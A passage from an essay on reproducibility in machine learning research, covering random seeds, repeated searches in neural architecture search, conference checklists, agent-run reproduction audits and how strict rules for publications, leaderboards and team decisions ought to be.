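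Finally, other people can repeat the experiment. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is now an official track of the 2026 conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* gives instructions for coding agents in a joint effort with AlphaXiv to reproduce the major claims of every paper at ICML, another large conference. If agents can do this cheaply, much of the fourth premise's difficulty disappears for small experiments. As a rough guide to the cost, two of the audits by Ning and colleagues, on the database and on a simulated chemical catalyst, used 923 agent sessions and cost $115 in total, or about 12 cents a session.

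Outside reproduction also tests for mistakes that the original team would repeat with every seed. But it comes after publication, when others may already have built on the claim. A single attempt is also as noisy as one original run. If a method is better on average by half a standard deviation, it will still score worse in a single new comparison 36% of the time. An agent that reruns the published code with the published seeds will probably get the published result whether or not the method is better.

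### A checklist for architecture search

Researchers in architecture search have already tried to adopt rules like these. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* surveyed methods from leading conferences in 2019 and found that no one else could reproduce any of the results exactly, because the researchers had not released their random seeds. All but two of the papers reported only the best network found, apparently from a single search.

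Later that year, Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter proposed 14 rules in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* and turned them into a checklist. The rules resemble those of evolutionary computation. Researchers should release their code, compare methods on the same data with the same training recipe, include random search, report how they tuned each method, and repeat every method with several seeds. They should also count all the computation. If a method runs k searches, each taking time T_search, and spends T_valid checking each result before choosing one, its cost is

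k(T_search + T_valid),

and not the time of the one search that produced the winner.

The rule on repetition has a large gap besides its exception for tight compute budgets. Lindauer and Hutter say reviewers should not expect many runs of methods that train a shared network during the search, because such methods must still do that training even when a table supplies the final scores. But these are the methods that usually have only three published runs, so the exemption applies where evidence is weakest. For other methods, Lindauer and Hutter recommend extensive tests on tables of stored results, with a few experiments on harder problems.

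Some researchers took up the checklist. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (2021) answers it point by point and reports 100 trials per experiment, using stored results. *Introducing Reproducibility Reviews*, by Hutter, Guyon and colleagues, explains that the AutoML conference recruited volunteers in 2022 to check authors' answers and try to repeat their steps. By 2023 the conference required every paper to include a checklist that combined the architecture-search questions with those of NeurIPS, according to *Documentation for the automl Package* (2023).

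Some later papers do answer the questions in the conference's checklist. *Sample-Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Transfer Learning for Heterogeneous Search Spaces* (Deshwal, Cakmak and colleagues, 2024) attaches the checklist and reports 100 repetitions of every experiment. *confopt* (2025) answers "yes" on repeated runs, uncertainty and statistical significance, and *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) answers "yes" on repeated runs and seeds. These papers show that some researchers use the checklist, but not how many follow it. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of a thousand papers, was still encouraging researchers to attach it. Two of the 2026 systems, AgentNAS and OpenArchEvo, base their main results on single searches.

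The wording also makes compliance easy. The *NAS checklist* includes a question about whether authors performed multiple runs and reported seeds, but it sets no minimum number of runs. A lenient reader could answer "yes" for three training runs of one chosen network, even if the search ran only once. A more useful form would have authors report the number of independent searches, the number of training runs per search, and the spread of results across both.

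Other conferences are even more cautious. AISTATS requires papers for its 2026 meeting to include a reproducibility checklist. IJCAI tells reviewers in its 2026 guidelines not to treat missing code, data or full proofs as a key reason for rejection, though they may find such a paper less convincing. Experience with architecture search suggests that a conference can get researchers to fill in a form within a few years, but that the form alone doesn't get them to repeat expensive searches more often.

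### Papers, leaderboards and decisions inside a team

How strict a rule should be depends on who bears the cost of a mistake.

| Where people use the result | What a false result does | A suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Others adopt the method or build on it | Report the runs, their spread and what varied between them, or make a narrower claim |
| Leaderboard | Later entrants have to beat a lucky score | Require a fixed number of runs and a minimum margin, with seeds chosen by the organiser |
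| Decision inside a team | The team wastes its own time and compute | Allow single runs, but test again before a costly commitment |

For publications, no single number of runs suits every claim, so a rule about how claims are worded would work better than a fixed minimum. Authors who ran a search once could publish the network it found and say that their method *can* find such a network. To say that it finds better networks than a rival, they would need repeated searches or one of the substitutes. This would also answer the objection that binding rules shut out people with little money, since they could still publish what they found.

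Leaderboards can be stricter, because the organiser chooses a task small enough to repeat. The NanoGPT speedrun requires p < 0.01, which is practical because a run takes less than two minutes. For longer tasks, the organiser could accept single runs for most entries and repeat only those that would take first place.

Requiring statistical significance for every decision within a team would do harm. A search may reasonably follow noisy scores if it re-tests its best candidates later, since most early mistakes then do little damage. Suppose two optimisers use the same compute and one is better by half a standard deviation (0.5σ). Choosing between them after a single run of each loses 0.18σ on average, and four runs of each reduce that loss to 0.12σ. The gain of 0.06σ doesn't justify six extra runs if the team will train only one more small model, but it easily does if the choice will affect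 a training run a thousand times as large.

A result first used internally can also become a public claim. A team may keep a change after one good run because trying it took few resources, and months later the result may appear in a paper or in a company's report on how much AI speeds up its research. Outsiders will then rely on it, so the team should repeat the comparison with new seeds before citing it.
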